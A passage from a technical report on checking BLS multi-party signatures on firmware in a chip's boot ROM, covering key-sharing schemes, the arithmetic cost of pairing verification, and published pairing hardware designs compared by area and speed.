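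The table gives sizes for compressed points, which consist of the x-coordinate and a few extra bits, one of which selects y. Adding two points requires both coordinates. For a 48-byte key, recovering y takes a square root modulo p, which requires several hundred multiplications, while the addition itself takes fewer than twenty. Storing both coordinates avoids the square roots but doubles the space for keys.

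The last row uses an idea from the 2018 note by Boneh and colleagues. Nine approvers can form 126 different groups of five. The council adds up each group's keys in advance and arranges the 126 sums in a hash tree, where each hash covers the two below it. The fuses store the root. An update comes with one summed key and the seven hashes that connect it to the root. The chip computes a few hashes and adds no points, and the key's position in the tree identifies the signers.

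The tree also removes the need for the boot code to count signers. With a list of signers, the boot code has to check that five approvers signed, and an attacker who made the chip skip that check could get an image accepted with one approver's genuine signature. The tree avoids this because it contains only groups of five. A threshold scheme doesn't need the check either, because the number five is built into the polynomial and appears nowhere on the chip.

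When all nine members must sign, as Aarne and Petrie propose for new firmware, the chip can store the sum of their keys as a single 96-byte key and check the aggregate like any other BLS signature. It then needs neither a list nor a tree, and the members avoid distributed key generation.

### Replacing a member

A threshold group can change its members without any change to the chip, because the public key stays the same. The holders run a protocol similar to the share refresh, but give the new shares to the new group. Former members must erase their old shares, because any five who kept theirs could still sign, and nobody could tell from the signature that they had.

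Separate keys can't be refreshed this way. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out that a thief who learns one member's key can sign as that member as long as the public key stays in use. The designer can include spare keys and a fuse for revoking each key, as existing chips do for ordinary signing keys. Three spares would add 288 bytes to the list, but the council would have to decide before manufacture who holds them.

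Boneh and colleagues get around this with two levels of keys. The members share one long-term key, whose shares they can refresh, and use it to sign a list of their current individual keys. The individual keys sign messages. For firmware, the chip would store only the long-term key, and each update would include the signed list. Because the list and the firmware image are different messages, the chip can check an aggregate of their two signatures with three pairings instead of four, provided the members have also proved possession of the long-term key.

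In that design the public verifier can't tell when somebody made a signature, so old lists stay valid. A chip can reject old lists by storing a minimum version number, as it does for firmware. Expelling a member is harder, because every member must sign the new list, including the one being expelled. A lower threshold would solve this, but any group large enough to meet it could then put false keys on the list in other members' names.

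### Rules about who must sign

Some councils will want more than a count of approvals. Suppose four approvers belong to one bloc and five to another, and an update needs five approvals with at least two from each bloc. With a list of signers, the chip counts the bits for each bloc as well as the total. Of the 126 possible groups of five, 100 satisfy the rule, and in the tree design the council leaves out the other 26.

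Aarne and Petrie's scheme can also use the same nine keys for all three thresholds. The signed message specifies the kind of act it authorises, and the chip applies the threshold for that kind.

Threshold keys can also express the bloc rule, though less directly. The members can build the private key as a sum u + v + w, where any two members of the first bloc can sign with u, any two of the second with v, and any five of the nine with w. Each approver sends two partial signatures, and the chip still checks one 48-byte signature against one key. With a list, an auditor can read the rule in the boot code, but with a threshold key nobody can confirm the rule by inspecting the chip, because it exists only in how the members divided the key.

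The two approaches also handle weighted voting differently. A chip with a list adds up the signers' weights and compares the total with a minimum. In a threshold scheme, a member with three votes can hold three shares and send three partial signatures.

Accountable-subgroup multisignatures combine a list of signers with a single stored key. Micali, Ohta and Reyzin formalised them in *Accountable-Subgroup Multisignatures* (2001), and Boneh, Drijvers and Neven gave a BLS version in *Compact Multi-signatures for Smaller Blockchains* (2018). In the BLS version, all n members jointly sign a statement of each member's place in the group. Each member keeps the signature on their own place as a membership key and adds it to every signature they make. The chip stores one combined key for the whole group and can apply any rule to the list of signers. For nine members this saves 768 bytes of keys, but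 the signature grows to 144 bytes and the check needs a third pairing, which is a poor trade-off on a chip. The scheme is more useful for large groups. For a 50-of-100 Bitcoin wallet, it would take almost 60 times less space than separate signatures.

In *Pairing-based Accountable Subgroup Multi-signatures with Verifiable Group Setup*, Ağırtaş and Yayla (2022) proposed schemes that need one fewer pairing. In a November 2026 revision, they report that one of the schemes verifies in 1.3 to 1.6 milliseconds for groups of up to 256. They also report that the group setup in their first version was vulnerable to a rogue-key attack. The fix includes a change to the message hash, which could not be applied to a verifier fixed in boot ROM.

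## What the chip computes to verify a BLS signature

Whether the approvers share one key or add up signatures from separate keys, the chip ends up with one public key pk in G2, one message m and one 48-byte signature σ. It has to decide whether e(σ, g2) = e(H(m), pk). Moving both pairings to the same side gives

e(−σ, g2) · e(H(m), pk) = 1,

where −σ is σ with its y-coordinate negated. This form takes less work, because the two pairings can share their second half.

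Boneh and colleagues specify a procedure in which the verifier decodes the signature, checks that it lies in G1, validates the public key and hashes the message to the curve before computing any pairing. The natural unit for measuring this work is the field multiplication, which is a multiplication modulo the 381-bit prime p. In *A Low-Power BLS12-381 Pairing Crypto-Processor for Internet-of-Things Security Applications* (2022), Banerjee and Chandrakasan found that arithmetic modulo such primes, especially multiplication, accounts for more than 90% of the computation in software implementations of pairing-based cryptography. Their counts, used below, treat a squaring as a multiplication.

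### From 48 bytes to a point in G1

A compressed signature consists of the 381-bit x-coordinate and three flag bits. *Pairing-Friendly Curves* (Sakemi, Kanno and Wahby, 2026), another internet draft, requires the decoder to reject any x ≥ p, so that no point has two compressed encodings.

To recover y, the chip computes x³ + 4 and takes its square root modulo p. Because p leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, the root is (x³ + 4) raised to the power (p + 1)/4. If squaring the result doesn't give x³ + 4 back, the curve has no point with that x, and the chip rejects the signature. The exponent has 379 bits, of which 229 are 1s. The simplest method squares once for each bit after the first and does an extra multiplication if that bit is 1, for a total of 378 + 228 = 606 multiplications, including squarings.

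The chip now has a point on the curve, but the point may not be in G1. The curve has about 2³⁸¹ points and G1 only about 2²⁵⁵, so roughly one curve point in 2¹²⁶ is in G1. Sakemi and colleagues regard the subgroup check, which tests whether the point is in G1, as a precondition for the pairing rather than a defence, since the pairing isn't defined for points outside G1.

The obvious check multiplies the point by r and tests whether the result is zero, which takes about 4,850 multiplications with Banerjee and Chandrakasan's general routine. A shortcut uses a number γ, other than 1, whose cube is 1 modulo p. Multiplying a point's x-coordinate by γ leaves x³ unchanged, so φ(x, y) = (γx, y) is also on the curve. The points P, φ(P) and φ(φ(P)) have the same y-coordinate, so they lie on a horizontal line and their sum is zero. If φ(P) = cP for some number c, then (c² + c + 1)P = 0.

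The whole BLS12-381 curve is derived from one 64-bit number, here called z, and r = z⁴ − z² + 1. If c = z² − 1, then c² + c + 1 = r, so the chip only has to test whether φ(P) = (z² − 1)P. Any point that passes satisfies rP = 0 and is in G1. With the right choice between the two possible values of γ, every point of G1 passes.

On the toy curve, where H = (8, 3) generates a group of seven points, γ = 9 and c = 2 work, because 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. φ maps H to (9·8, 3) = (7, 3), which is 2H, so H passes. φ maps (2, 5) to (5, 5), but doubling (2, 5) gives (12, 9), so the chip would reject that point.

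Multiplying by z is cheap. Its absolute value is

|z| = 2⁶³ + 2⁶² + 2⁶⁰ + 2⁵⁷ + 2⁴⁸ + 2¹⁶,

which has only six ones in binary, so the multiplication takes 63 doublings and five additions. The check needs two of these multiplications. Formulas listed by Pan, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Finesse*, a framework for designing pairing hardware, take 7 multiplications for a doubling and 16 for an addition, which puts the check at about 1,050. *Computing the Optimal Ate Pairing over the BLS12-381 Curve* gives a similar test with the multiplier (z² − 1)/3, about half as long as r.

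The public key also needs a subgroup check and must not be the point at infinity. The point at infinity is the public key for the secret key zero, and under it the point at infinity is a valid signature on every message. Boneh and colleagues allow a verifier to remember that it has validated a key. A manufacturer can also validate the key before the factory burns the key's hash into the fuses, so a chip that finds a matching hash doesn't need to validate the key itself. If the key arrives uncompressed, the chip doesn't need to compute a square root for it either.

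### Hashing the firmware to a point

RFC 9380, an IETF specification, defines the hash-to-curve procedure. For G1 it works as follows:

1. Five runs of SHA-256 turn the message and a fixed label into 128 bytes. The chip reads these as two 512-bit numbers and reduces both modulo p. The numbers are much longer than p so that the remainders are very nearly uniform.
2. A formula maps each number to a point on a curve.
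3. The chip adds the two points.
4. It multiplies the sum by |z| + 1, which moves it into G1.

On the toy curve, the last step is to multiply by 3. This takes the point (2, 5), which is outside the group of seven, to (8, 3), which is inside it.

The formula in the second step requires a curve of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B in which neither A nor B is zero. BLS12-381 has no x term, so A is zero and the formula cannot be used on it directly. The code documented in *Class BLS12_381G1MapToCurve*, part of the open-source cryptographic library Bouncy Castle, instead applies the formula on a related curve and maps the resulting point back to BLS12-381 with a second formula.

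A single mapped point is easy to distinguish from a random one, because the map misses some points of the curve and hits others more often. The sum of two mapped points doesn't have this weakness. Boneh and colleagues permit using only one map, which takes less computation, but the configurations they define for BLS12-381 use two.

Banerjee and Chandrakasan count 1,897 multiplications for the whole procedure. Each map includes an exponentiation about as long as the square root above, so the two maps probably account for about 1,200 of them.

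### Fields of degree 2, 6 and 12

A pairing's result is an element whose r-th power is 1. Among the numbers modulo p, the only such element is 1. The others first appear in a field with p¹² elements, because 12 is the smallest k for which r divides pᵏ − 1. Implementers build this field by extending the numbers modulo p in stages, much as the complex numbers extend the real numbers.

| Field | An element | Rule | Bytes | Multiplications per product |
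|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 1 | a number modulo p | | 48 | 1 |
| Degree 2 | a + bu, with a and b of degree 1 | u² = −1 | 96 | 3 |
| Degree 6 | a + bv + cv², with a, b and c of degree 2 | v³ = 1 + u | 288 | 18 |
| Degree 12 | a + bw, with a and b of degree 6 | w² = v | 576 | 54 |

The product of a + bu and c + du is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)u. Computing this directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd. A similar trick reduces the nine products at the next stage to six. Together, these tricks reduce the number of multiplications for a product in the degree-12 field from 144 to 54, but require more additions. Banerjee and Chandrakasan report that the tricks cut the energy for a pairing by 35%.

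Points of G1 have coordinates in the degree-1 field. Points of G2 lie on the related curve y² = x³ + 4(1 + u) and take twice as many bytes because their coordinates are in the degree-2 field.

Raising an element of these fields to the power p also takes very little computation. In the degree-2 field, it turns a + bu into a − bu. In the degree-12 field, it takes a few sign changes and multiplications by stored constants, and raising to the power p⁶ turns a + bw into a − bw.

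### The Miller loop

The first half of a pairing takes a point P from G1 and a point Q from G2. It computes |z|·Q by doubling and adding. Each of these operations involves a line, the tangent at a point or the line through two points. The loop puts P's coordinates into the equation of each line and multiplies the resulting values together:

```
T = Q
f = 1
for each bit of |z| after the first, starting from the top:
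    f = f² · (tangent at T, evaluated at P)
    T = 2T
    if the bit is 1:
        f = f · (line through T and Q, evaluated at P)
        T = T + Q
return f
```

The loop has 63 doublings and five additions, so it uses 68 lines. Q determines a single function, and the result f is the value of that function at P. *On Proving Pairings* (Novakovic and Eagen, 2024) points out that the number of coefficients in such a function grows in proportion to the multiplier. Here the multiplier is nearly 2⁶⁴, so the function is too long to write out. Victor Miller's algorithm evaluates it without writing it out.

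Since z is negative, a full pairing also changes the sign of the w part of f at the end. A signature check can omit this step because the sign change doesn't affect whether the result is 1.

Banerjee and Chandrakasan count 7,050 multiplications for the loop, and standard formulas give a similar total. Squaring f takes 36 multiplications. Doubling T and evaluating the tangent takes 25, using a method quoted by Novakovic and Eagen. Multiplying f by the tangent's value takes about 39 instead of 54, because half of that value's components are zero. A doubling step therefore takes about 100 multiplications, and an addition step, which doesn't square f, takes about 80. That gives 6,700 for the loop.

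### The final exponentiation

Two Miller loops for equal pairings can return different elements of the degree-12 field, because a Miller loop determines the pairing only up to a factor that is an r-th power. Raising the result to the power (p¹² − 1)/r removes this factor, because it turns cʳ into c to the power p¹² − 1, which is 1 for every nonzero c in the field.

For example, modulo 13 with r = 3, the exponent is 12/3 = 4. The nonzero cubes are 1, 5, 8 and 12, and the fourth power of each is 1. The numbers 2 and 10 differ by a factor of 5, which is a cube, so they have the same fourth power, 3.

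At full size the exponent has about 4,300 bits, but it splits into factors:

(p¹² − 1)/r = (p⁶ − 1) · (p² + 1) · (p⁴ − p² + 1)/r.

The first two factors, known as the easy part, need one inversion, two multiplications in the degree-12 field and some of the nearly free powers of p. The last factor, the hard part, still has about 1,270 bits, according to Bouncy Castle's *BLS12_381Pairing*. A decomposition from Hayashida, Hayasaka and Teruya (2020), in *Efficient Final Exponentiation via Cyclotomic Structure for Pairings*, rewrites it as

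(|z| + 1)² · (p − |z|) · (z² + p² − 1)/3 + 1.

The chip can then compute the hard part with five exponentiations by numbers of about 64 bits, plus more powers of p. After the easy part, squaring takes fewer multiplications than usual, and inverting only requires changing a sign. The total is 8,339 multiplications. *Fast Final Exponentiation on BW and BLS Curves with Even Embedding Degrees* (Nyamsi, Fouotsa and Tcheka, 2025) proposes a sequence for the hard part that uses fewer multiplications on curves of this type.

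### Adding up the work

| Step | Input | Output | Field multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompression | 48-byte signature | point σ on the curve | about 610 |
| Subgroup check | σ | accept or reject | about 1,050 |
| Hash-to-curve | message | H(m) in G1 | 1,897 |
| Two Miller loops | −σ with g2, H(m) with pk | two elements of degree 12 | 14,100 |
| Final exponentiation | product of the two elements | one element of GT | 8,339 |
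| Comparison | the element of GT | accept if it is 1 | 0 |

Banerjee and Chandrakasan don't publish a total for this check, but their counts add up to 2 × 7,050 + 8,339 + 1,897 = 24,336 multiplications. The estimates for decompression and the subgroup check bring that to about 26,000. Multiplying one point of G1 by a 255-bit number takes them 5,455 multiplications, so checking a signature takes nearly five times as many. A verifier that computed the two pairings separately and compared the results would need another 8,339 multiplications.

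Pan and colleagues put the Miller loop at about 40% of a pairing and the final exponentiation at about 60%. A signature check has two loops but only one final exponentiation, so the loops account for 58% of the 24,336. Improving the exponentiation will therefore speed up a signature check by a smaller percentage than it speeds up a single pairing.

### What a chip with a fixed key can skip

The two loops use the same multiplier z, so they can run as one. The chip keeps a single f, squares it once per step, and multiplies it by one line value per pairing. This saves the second loop's 63 squarings, or about 2,270 multiplications, and the only extra storage it needs is for a second T. The saving is larger in products of more pairings, where Banerjee and Chandrakasan report that sharing the loop as well as the exponentiation saves another 30% of the energy.

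A fixed key also reduces the chip's work. The lines in a Miller loop depend only on Q, and the chip uses P only to evaluate them. The two Qs in the check are g2, which never changes, and pk, which the manufacturer knows in advance. A server can therefore compute all 68 lines for each point once, and the chip can read them from a table.

A line has three coefficients in the degree-2 field, each 96 bytes long. Dividing all three by one of them leaves two to store. This is the approach in *Optimal Ate Pairing*, the design notes for OpenVM, a system that proves programs ran correctly.

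| Coefficients stored | Bytes per line | Table for one point | Tables for g2 and pk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 192 | 13,056 bytes | 26,112 bytes |
| Three | 288 | 19,584 bytes | 39,168 bytes |

With two coefficients per line, the chip must first compute x/y and 1/y for each P. One inversion, which takes 608 multiplications, is enough for both points, and the 1 in every line saves more work in the later products than the inversion adds.

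With tables, a doubling step needs only about four multiplications to evaluate the stored line at P, instead of 25 to compute T and its tangent. Over both loops this saves about 3,000 multiplications, or 14% of what remains after merging the loops, which is a small saving for 26 KB of memory. The chip also no longer has to add or double points in G2, so the boot ROM can leave out a good deal of code that nobody could repair later.

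The table for g2 can be stored in ROM. The table for pk could arrive with the firmware if the fuses hold a hash of the table instead of a hash of the key. Hashing 13 KB takes about 205 calls to SHA-256's compression function, which adds little to the work of hashing the firmware.

With a list of nine separate keys, the sum of the signers' keys isn't known in advance, so the chip can store only the line table for g2. The hash tree of 126 summed keys avoids this problem because each leaf can be the hash of the line table for one group of five signers. The update then includes the table for the group that signed.

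### A witness in place of the final exponentiation

Novakovic and Eagen found a way to avoid most of the final exponentiation when the verifier only needs to check whether the result is 1. The result is 1 exactly when the product F of the two Miller loops is an r-th power, F = cʳ. Someone else can find c and send it to the verifier, which then only has to confirm that cʳ = F. In the example modulo 13, a verifier that receives c = 7 can confirm that 5 is a cube by computing 7³ = 343 = 5.

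Computing cʳ directly would take 254 squarings in the degree-12 field and save nothing. But a suitable multiple of r is much easier to use as an exponent. Novakovic and Eagen work out the details for an older curve, BN254. For BLS12-381, the formulas that define p and r give

p − z = r · (z − 1)²/3,

so p − z is a multiple of r. Raising a number to the power p is nearly free, and since z is negative, the remaining exponent is |z|, the same one that controls the Miller loop.

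The server supplies two numbers: d, which is the inverse of a suitable root, and a correction factor u from the degree-6 field, which is needed because not every r-th power is also a (p − z)-th power. The chip accepts if

F · d^(p−z) · u = 1.

The chip starts the Miller loop with f = d instead of f = 1 and multiplies by d again whenever a bit of |z| is 1. The loop's squarings then compute d to the power |z| along with F. At the end, the chip multiplies by dᵖ and u. This takes about 375 multiplications instead of 8,339.

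A dishonest server cannot make an invalid signature pass by sending false values. If the equation holds, it still holds when both sides are raised to the power (p¹² − 1)/r. The factor with d then becomes 1 because p − z is a multiple of r. The factor with u also becomes 1, because this exponent is a multiple of p⁶ − 1 and every nonzero element of the degree-6 field gives 1 when raised to the power p⁶ − 1. F raised to the same power must therefore be 1, which means the signature is genuine. Sending zero for d or u fails because the left side would be 0. A test written as F · u = c^(p−z) would have to exclude zeros explicitly, because c = u = 0 would pass with any signature.

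The estimates for the successive savings are as follows. They include hash-to-curve but leave out decompression and the subgroup check.

| Method | Field multiplications | Line tables | Added to the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairings | 32,675 | none | none |
| One final exponentiation | 24,336 | none | none |
| One merged Miller loop | about 22,100 | none | none |
| Stored lines | about 19,100 | 26 to 39 KB | none |
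| Witness | about 11,100 | 26 to 39 KB | 864 bytes |

A chip can also use the witness without the line tables, for a total of about 14,100. This looks like the better choice for most boot ROMs, because the witness adds only 864 bytes to an update, while the line tables take 26 KB of on-chip memory, which may be hard to spare. The server computes the witness once for each signed message, and the chip can reuse it every time it starts.

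OpenVM applies the method to BLS12-381 in proofs about programs, not in firmware. The signature draft does not define a witness format. A manufacturer who put the method in ROM would have to define one, write test cases for it and keep the release server able to produce witnesses for as long as the chips are in use.

The chip can also skip the square root if the update contains both coordinates of σ. It then only has to confirm that y² = x³ + 4, which takes three multiplications instead of about 600. The extra coordinate adds 48 bytes to the update.

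### Which group should hold the signature

The analysis above assumes signatures in G1 and keys in G2. The short-key arrangement swaps the groups, so the check becomes e(g1, σ) = e(pk, H(m)), and the points in G2 are σ and H(m). Both change with every update, so the chip can't store their lines in advance. The fixed points g1 and pk take the place of P, and knowing P in advance saves almost nothing.

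Hashing into G2 also takes more work. The map needs square roots in the degree-2 field, where the simple formula with (p + 1)/4 doesn't apply. The multiplier that moves the sum into the group has 636 bits instead of 64, although RFC 9380 describes a faster equivalent. The subgroup check, however, takes about the same amount of work in both arrangements. In G2 it needs one multiplication by z instead of two, which roughly balances the extra work in the arithmetic, for a total of about 1,200.

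Short signatures are the better choice for firmware. Short keys save a few hundred bytes, but that doesn't make up for the harder hashing and the loss of stored lines. Verification could still be fast with short keys, because a merged loop and a witness work in either arrangement.

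## Silicon area and latency of pairing hardware

The 24,336 field multiplications in a BLS check can run in software on the root of trust's small processor, with no new circuits. If the root of trust already has a unit for large-number arithmetic for ECDSA or RSA, the processor can send the multiplications there. A circuit designed for pairings takes the most silicon of the three options. Published times for one pairing range from a few seconds to less than a tenth of a millisecond.

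### Software on a small processor

zkmcu is one developer's open-source project for verifying zero-knowledge proofs on microcontrollers. zkmcu's *Benchmarks* gives times for a BLS12-381 pairing on a Raspberry Pi Pico 2 W, a hobbyist board whose chip contains two types of 32-bit processor. At 150 MHz, a pairing took 607 milliseconds on the Arm Cortex-M33 and 1,975 on Hazard3, a small RISC-V core. The Arm processor has an instruction that multiplies two 32-bit words and adds two more words to the product, which helps most with long numbers. On the older curve BN254, whose numbers take eight words instead of twelve, the times were much closer, at 535 and 707 milliseconds. OpenTitan and Caliptra both use small RISC-V processors, so the slower result is the more relevant one here.

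Banerjee and Chandrakasan count 15,389 multiplications in a single pairing, so a signature check takes 1.58 times as much work. That suggests a check would take about 1 second on the Arm processor and 3.1 seconds on the RISC-V core, excluding decompression and the subgroup check. A processor in a data-centre chip would probably have a faster clock. At 500 MHz, the RISC-V core would need about 0.9 seconds, or 0.5 seconds with the witness method, which avoids most of the final exponentiation.

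Memory may be a tighter limit than time. zkmcu's RAM use peaked at about 99 KB when checking a complete proof, which requires multiplying several pairings together. A signature check should need less. The benchmarks don't include code size, which matters just as much for a boot ROM.

In *Tiny keys hold big secrets*, Perazzo and Vallati (2025) tested pairing-based schemes on a sensor board with a Cortex-M3, an older Arm processor. They found earlier published timings too optimistic, and concluded that identity-based encryption, one of the main uses of pairings, is practical on such devices only at 80- or 100-bit security. They were concerned with devices that use pairings in everyday operation, whereas a server that restarts once a month can tolerate a much slower check.

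Gallay, Duc and Vizár, in *Threshold Signatures for Embedded Platforms*, measured threshold BLS signing on a 64 MHz microcontroller. It took 0.94 + 0.4t seconds with t signers, or 2.9 seconds with five. FROST, a threshold Schnorr scheme, took 0.6 seconds but normally needs two rounds of messages.

### How multiplier width trades area for time

Hardware saves time mainly by multiplying larger pieces of a number at once. Most pairing circuits use Montgomery multiplication, a 1985 method that replaces division by p with multiplications and shifts. Banerjee and Chandrakasan's circuit pads each number to 384 bits, splits it into s words and performs s(2s + 1) word multiplications.

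| Word size (bits) | Words per number | Word multiplications per field multiplication | Relative multiplier area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24 | 1,176 | 1 |
| 32 | 12 | 300 | 4 |
| 64 | 6 | 78 | 16 |
| 96 | 4 | 36 | 36 |

The last column assumes that a multiplier's area grows with the square of its width, which is roughly true of simple designs. Doubling the width then takes four times the area and does the work in about a quarter of the time, so the multiplier on its own is no more efficient. The gain comes from the memory, registers and control logic, which stay about the same size and are in use for less time. Banerjee and Chandrakasan found that 64-bit words used 50% less energy than 16-bit words and 25% less than 32-bit words. Going to 96 bits saved hardly any more, and they chose 64.

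Kammler, Zhang and colleagues (2009), in *Designing an ASIP for Cryptographic Pairings over Barreto-Naehrig Curves*, show what this does to a whole pairing. They added a multiplier of adjustable width to a 32-bit processor and compared nine variants on a curve with a 256-bit prime. Their areas and speeds come from synthesis, in which design software translates a circuit description into gates for a given manufacturing process, here 130 nm. These are the three variants with two memory banks:

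| Multiplier width (bits) | Cycles per field multiplication | Core area without memory (kGE) | One pairing (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 266 | 81 | 27.3 |
| 64 | 134 | 86 | 19.4 |
| 128 | 68 | 97 | 15.8 |

The widest multiplier is almost four times as fast as the narrowest and makes the core only 20% larger. But the pairing time falls by only 42%, because multiplications are only part of the work. The pairing's 17,913 multiplications take 4.8 million of its 9.0 million cycles with the narrowest multiplier, and 1.2 million of 5.3 million with the widest. The remaining cycles, about four million in both cases, go to other operations, including about 85,000 additions.

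Faster memory access speeds up that remainder. With the 128-bit multiplier, adding a second memory bank cut the pairing time from 19.2 to 15.8 milliseconds, but splitting the data memory in two made it 31% larger. Using four banks reduced the number of cycles but required a slower clock, so the pairing took longer.

### Reusing a big-number unit

Like a pairing, ECDSA consists mostly of multiplication and addition modulo a large prime, so a chip with ECDSA hardware may already have most of what a pairing needs. The operand widths can also be close. Caliptra's ECDSA curve has a 384-bit prime, and BLS12-381 has a 381-bit one. However, standard ECDSA curves use primes that allow a shortcut in the reduction step, and Kammler and colleagues point out that some elliptic-curve hardware supports only such primes. The primes of pairing curves don't have this form, so the designer has to check that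 the hardware accepts any modulus.

Lavice, El Mrabet and colleagues, in *Hardware Implementations of Pairings at Updated Security Levels*, tested a small general-purpose unit that adds, subtracts and multiplies modulo any prime. An ordinary processor sends it one instruction per operation. On a Kintex-7 FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable logic, a BLS12-381 pairing took 36.14 milliseconds. (The 42.7 milliseconds in the paper's abstract is for a different curve.) The design used 1,006 slices, the FPGA's basic blocks of logic, and none of its built-in multipliers.

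Its formula for multiplication time gives 403 cycles at 381 bits, compared with 24 for an addition. But additions are about six times as frequent, and together with the other minor operations they took about a quarter of the total time. Running some of them in parallel with multiplications made pairings on curves of this family about 12% faster. A pairing on a similar curve with a 461-bit prime needed 7,040 bytes of working memory, enough for 110 numbers and far less than the 99 KB in the software benchmark. The paper prints the 7,040 bytes as 7,040 kB, which must be a mistake.

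Adding a suitable accelerator to a chip that lacks one can take little silicon area. *Efficient Pairings and ECC for Embedded Systems* (Unterluggauer and Wenger, 2014) describes a 10.1 kGE accelerator added to an Arm Cortex-M0+. The complete system took up 49 kGE and computed a pairing on BN254 in 162 milliseconds at 48 MHz, compared with a little under a second for software alone on the same processor.

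### The MIT test chip

The strongest evidence about a dedicated pairing unit comes from Banerjee and Chandrakasan's MIT test chip, because it runs BLS12-381 and they measured it in silicon. TSMC made the chip in a 40 nm low-power process. The pairing unit has 112 kGE of logic and 16 KB of SRAM, and occupies a total of 0.2 mm².

The design centres on one 64-bit multiplier with eight 384-bit registers beside it. A 3 KB memory holds intermediate values, and a 12 KB memory holds inputs and results. A single pairing uses little of the 12 KB memory, which is there for hash-to-curve and products of several pairings. A firmware check needs both operations, but probably not all 12 KB.

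One pairing takes about 3.4 million cycles, or 221 cycles per field multiplication. The chip runs at up to 16 MHz at 0.66 volts and up to 90 MHz at 1.1 volts. The times below are cycles divided by clock speed, assuming that the rest of a signature check also takes 221 cycles per multiplication. The last row is hypothetical.

| Clock | One pairing | Signature check (24,336 multiplications) | Signature check with witness (14,100) |
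|---|---|---|---|
| 16 MHz | 212 ms | 336 ms | 195 ms |
| 90 MHz | 38 ms | 60 ms | 35 ms |
| 500 MHz | 7 ms | 11 ms | 6 ms |

Decompression and the subgroup check would increase the time from 60 milliseconds to about 64. A newer manufacturing process should allow a clock well above 90 MHz, so an AI accelerator with this design would probably be closer to the last row.

Banerjee and Chandrakasan report a pairing energy of 122 µJ at 16 MHz. At 90 MHz the unit draws 8.08 mW and uses about 305 µJ per pairing. A 700 W accelerator uses that much energy in about half a microsecond, so pairing energy can be ignored here, although energy was the main concern in designing the pairing chip.

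MIT's *A Low-Power Elliptic Curve Pairing Crypto-Processor For Secure Embedded Blockchain* reports that its hardware is more than 100 times faster than embedded software. The zkmcu result suggests a similar gap, since 1,975 milliseconds at 150 MHz is 296 million cycles, 87 times as many as the MIT processor needs.

### Pairings in a tenth of a millisecond

Pan and colleagues' framework, Finesse, generates much larger and faster circuits. Their one-core design for BN254 has an area of 1.77 mm² in a 40 nm process and computes a pairing in 82.7 microseconds at 769 MHz. Its multiplier takes operands as wide as the prime and can start a new multiplication every cycle, though each result takes 38 cycles. These figures come from synthesis, not a fabricated chip.

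The area figures appear inconsistent. A table gives 8.00 mm² for eight cores, while the drawing of a physical layout gives 7.992 mm² for four. Instruction memory takes up half the area of the one-core design, and additional cores share it, so eight cores should take about 8.0 mm², which matches the table, but four should take only about 4.4 mm². The extra space a layout needs for wiring may explain part of the difference. If the layout figure is more accurate, the one-core design would take about 3.2 mm² instead of 1.77 mm².

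For BLS12-381, Finesse produces a program of 74,100 instructions that runs at 0.87 instructions per cycle. A pairing then takes 85,000 cycles, or 111 microseconds if the circuit still runs at 769 MHz, and a signature check takes about 175 microseconds. Pan and colleagues found that area grows slightly faster than the number of bits in an element of the pairing's largest field, which is 3,039 for BN254 and 4,569 for BLS12-381. Scaling up from the BN254 core, one BLS12-381 core would take at least 2.7 mm², or 4.8 mm² if the estimate starts from the area after layout.

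Several other fast designs come from Makoto Ikeda's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. Pan and colleagues compare their work with the laboratory's 2019 engine for BN254, which had a latency of 56.2 microseconds and an area of 12.8 mm² in a 65 nm process. *Hardware Acceleration of Aggregate Signature Generation and Authentication by BLS Signature* (Masada, Nakayama and Ikeda, 2022) describes separate circuits for signing and verifying, using BLS12-381 instead of BN254. *High Speed ASIC Architectures for Aggregate Signature over BLS12-381* (Masada, Nakayama and Ikeda, 2023) describes hash-to-curve and pairing circuits designed for the lowest possible latency.

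*Design and Implementation of Certificateless Cryptography for IoT Applications*, by Fares, Wang and Bakiras, gives a time of 121 microseconds per pairing for the 2022 design, scaled to 90 MHz. At the design's own 138 MHz, a pairing would take about 79 microseconds.

Fares and colleagues also simulated a complete BLS12-381 signature check, which took 73.5 million cycles, or 7.35 seconds at 10 MHz. One pairing took 36.8 million cycles, so their circuit evidently computes two full pairings and compares the results. Sharing the final exponentiation between them would save 25 million cycles, about a third of the total. The circuit hashes to the curve by trying successive x-coordinates until it finds a point, so it would not accept signatures made with the RFC 9380 procedure.

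A fast circuit for the whole BLS signature check may not exist yet. Ikeda Lab's *Optimization of Advanced Cryptographic Design* says others have built fast hardware for pairings but not for the complete BLS scheme. The lab now wants to design such hardware.

Recent work on BLS and its curves is often aimed at servers, and the two examples here are of little use for a boot ROM that checks one signature. *Efficient SIMD Implementation of the BLS Signature Scheme Using Intel AVX-512* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) speeds up BLS on Intel processors that handle many numbers at once. *Locus* (2026) optimises circuits that add curve points for zero-knowledge proofs. The arithmetic circuits in one accelerator for such proofs can occupy 105 mm².

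### The designs compared

| Design | Curve | Process and clock | Area | One pairing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkmcu, RISC-V | BLS12-381 | software, 150 MHz | none added | 1,975 ms | measured on a board |
| zkmcu, Cortex-M33 | BLS12-381 | software, 150 MHz | none added | 607 ms | measured on a board |
| Fares and colleagues | BLS12-381 | 10 MHz | not given | 3,680 ms | simulation |
| Unterluggauer and Wenger | BN254 | 130 nm, 48 MHz | 49 kGE with processor | 162 ms | circuit design |
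| Banerjee and Chandrakasan | BLS12-381 | 40 nm, 90 MHz | 0.2 mm² (112 kGE and 16 KB) | 38 ms | fabricated chip, time from cycle count |
| Lavice and colleagues | BLS12-381 | Kintex-7 FPGA | 1,006 slices | 36 ms | working prototype |
| Kammler and colleagues | 256-bit BN | 130 nm, 338 MHz | 97 kGE without memory | 15.8 ms | synthesis |
| Pan and colleagues, one core | BN254 | 40 nm, 769 MHz | 1.77 mm² | 0.083 ms | synthesis |
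| Pan and colleagues, one core | BLS12-381 | 40 nm, 769 MHz | 2.7 to 4.8 mm² | 0.111 ms | estimate from instruction count |
| Masada and colleagues | BLS12-381 | 138 MHz | not given | 0.079 ms | second-hand figure |
| Ikeda's 2019 engine | BN254 | 65 nm | 12.8 mm² | 0.056 ms | second-hand figure |

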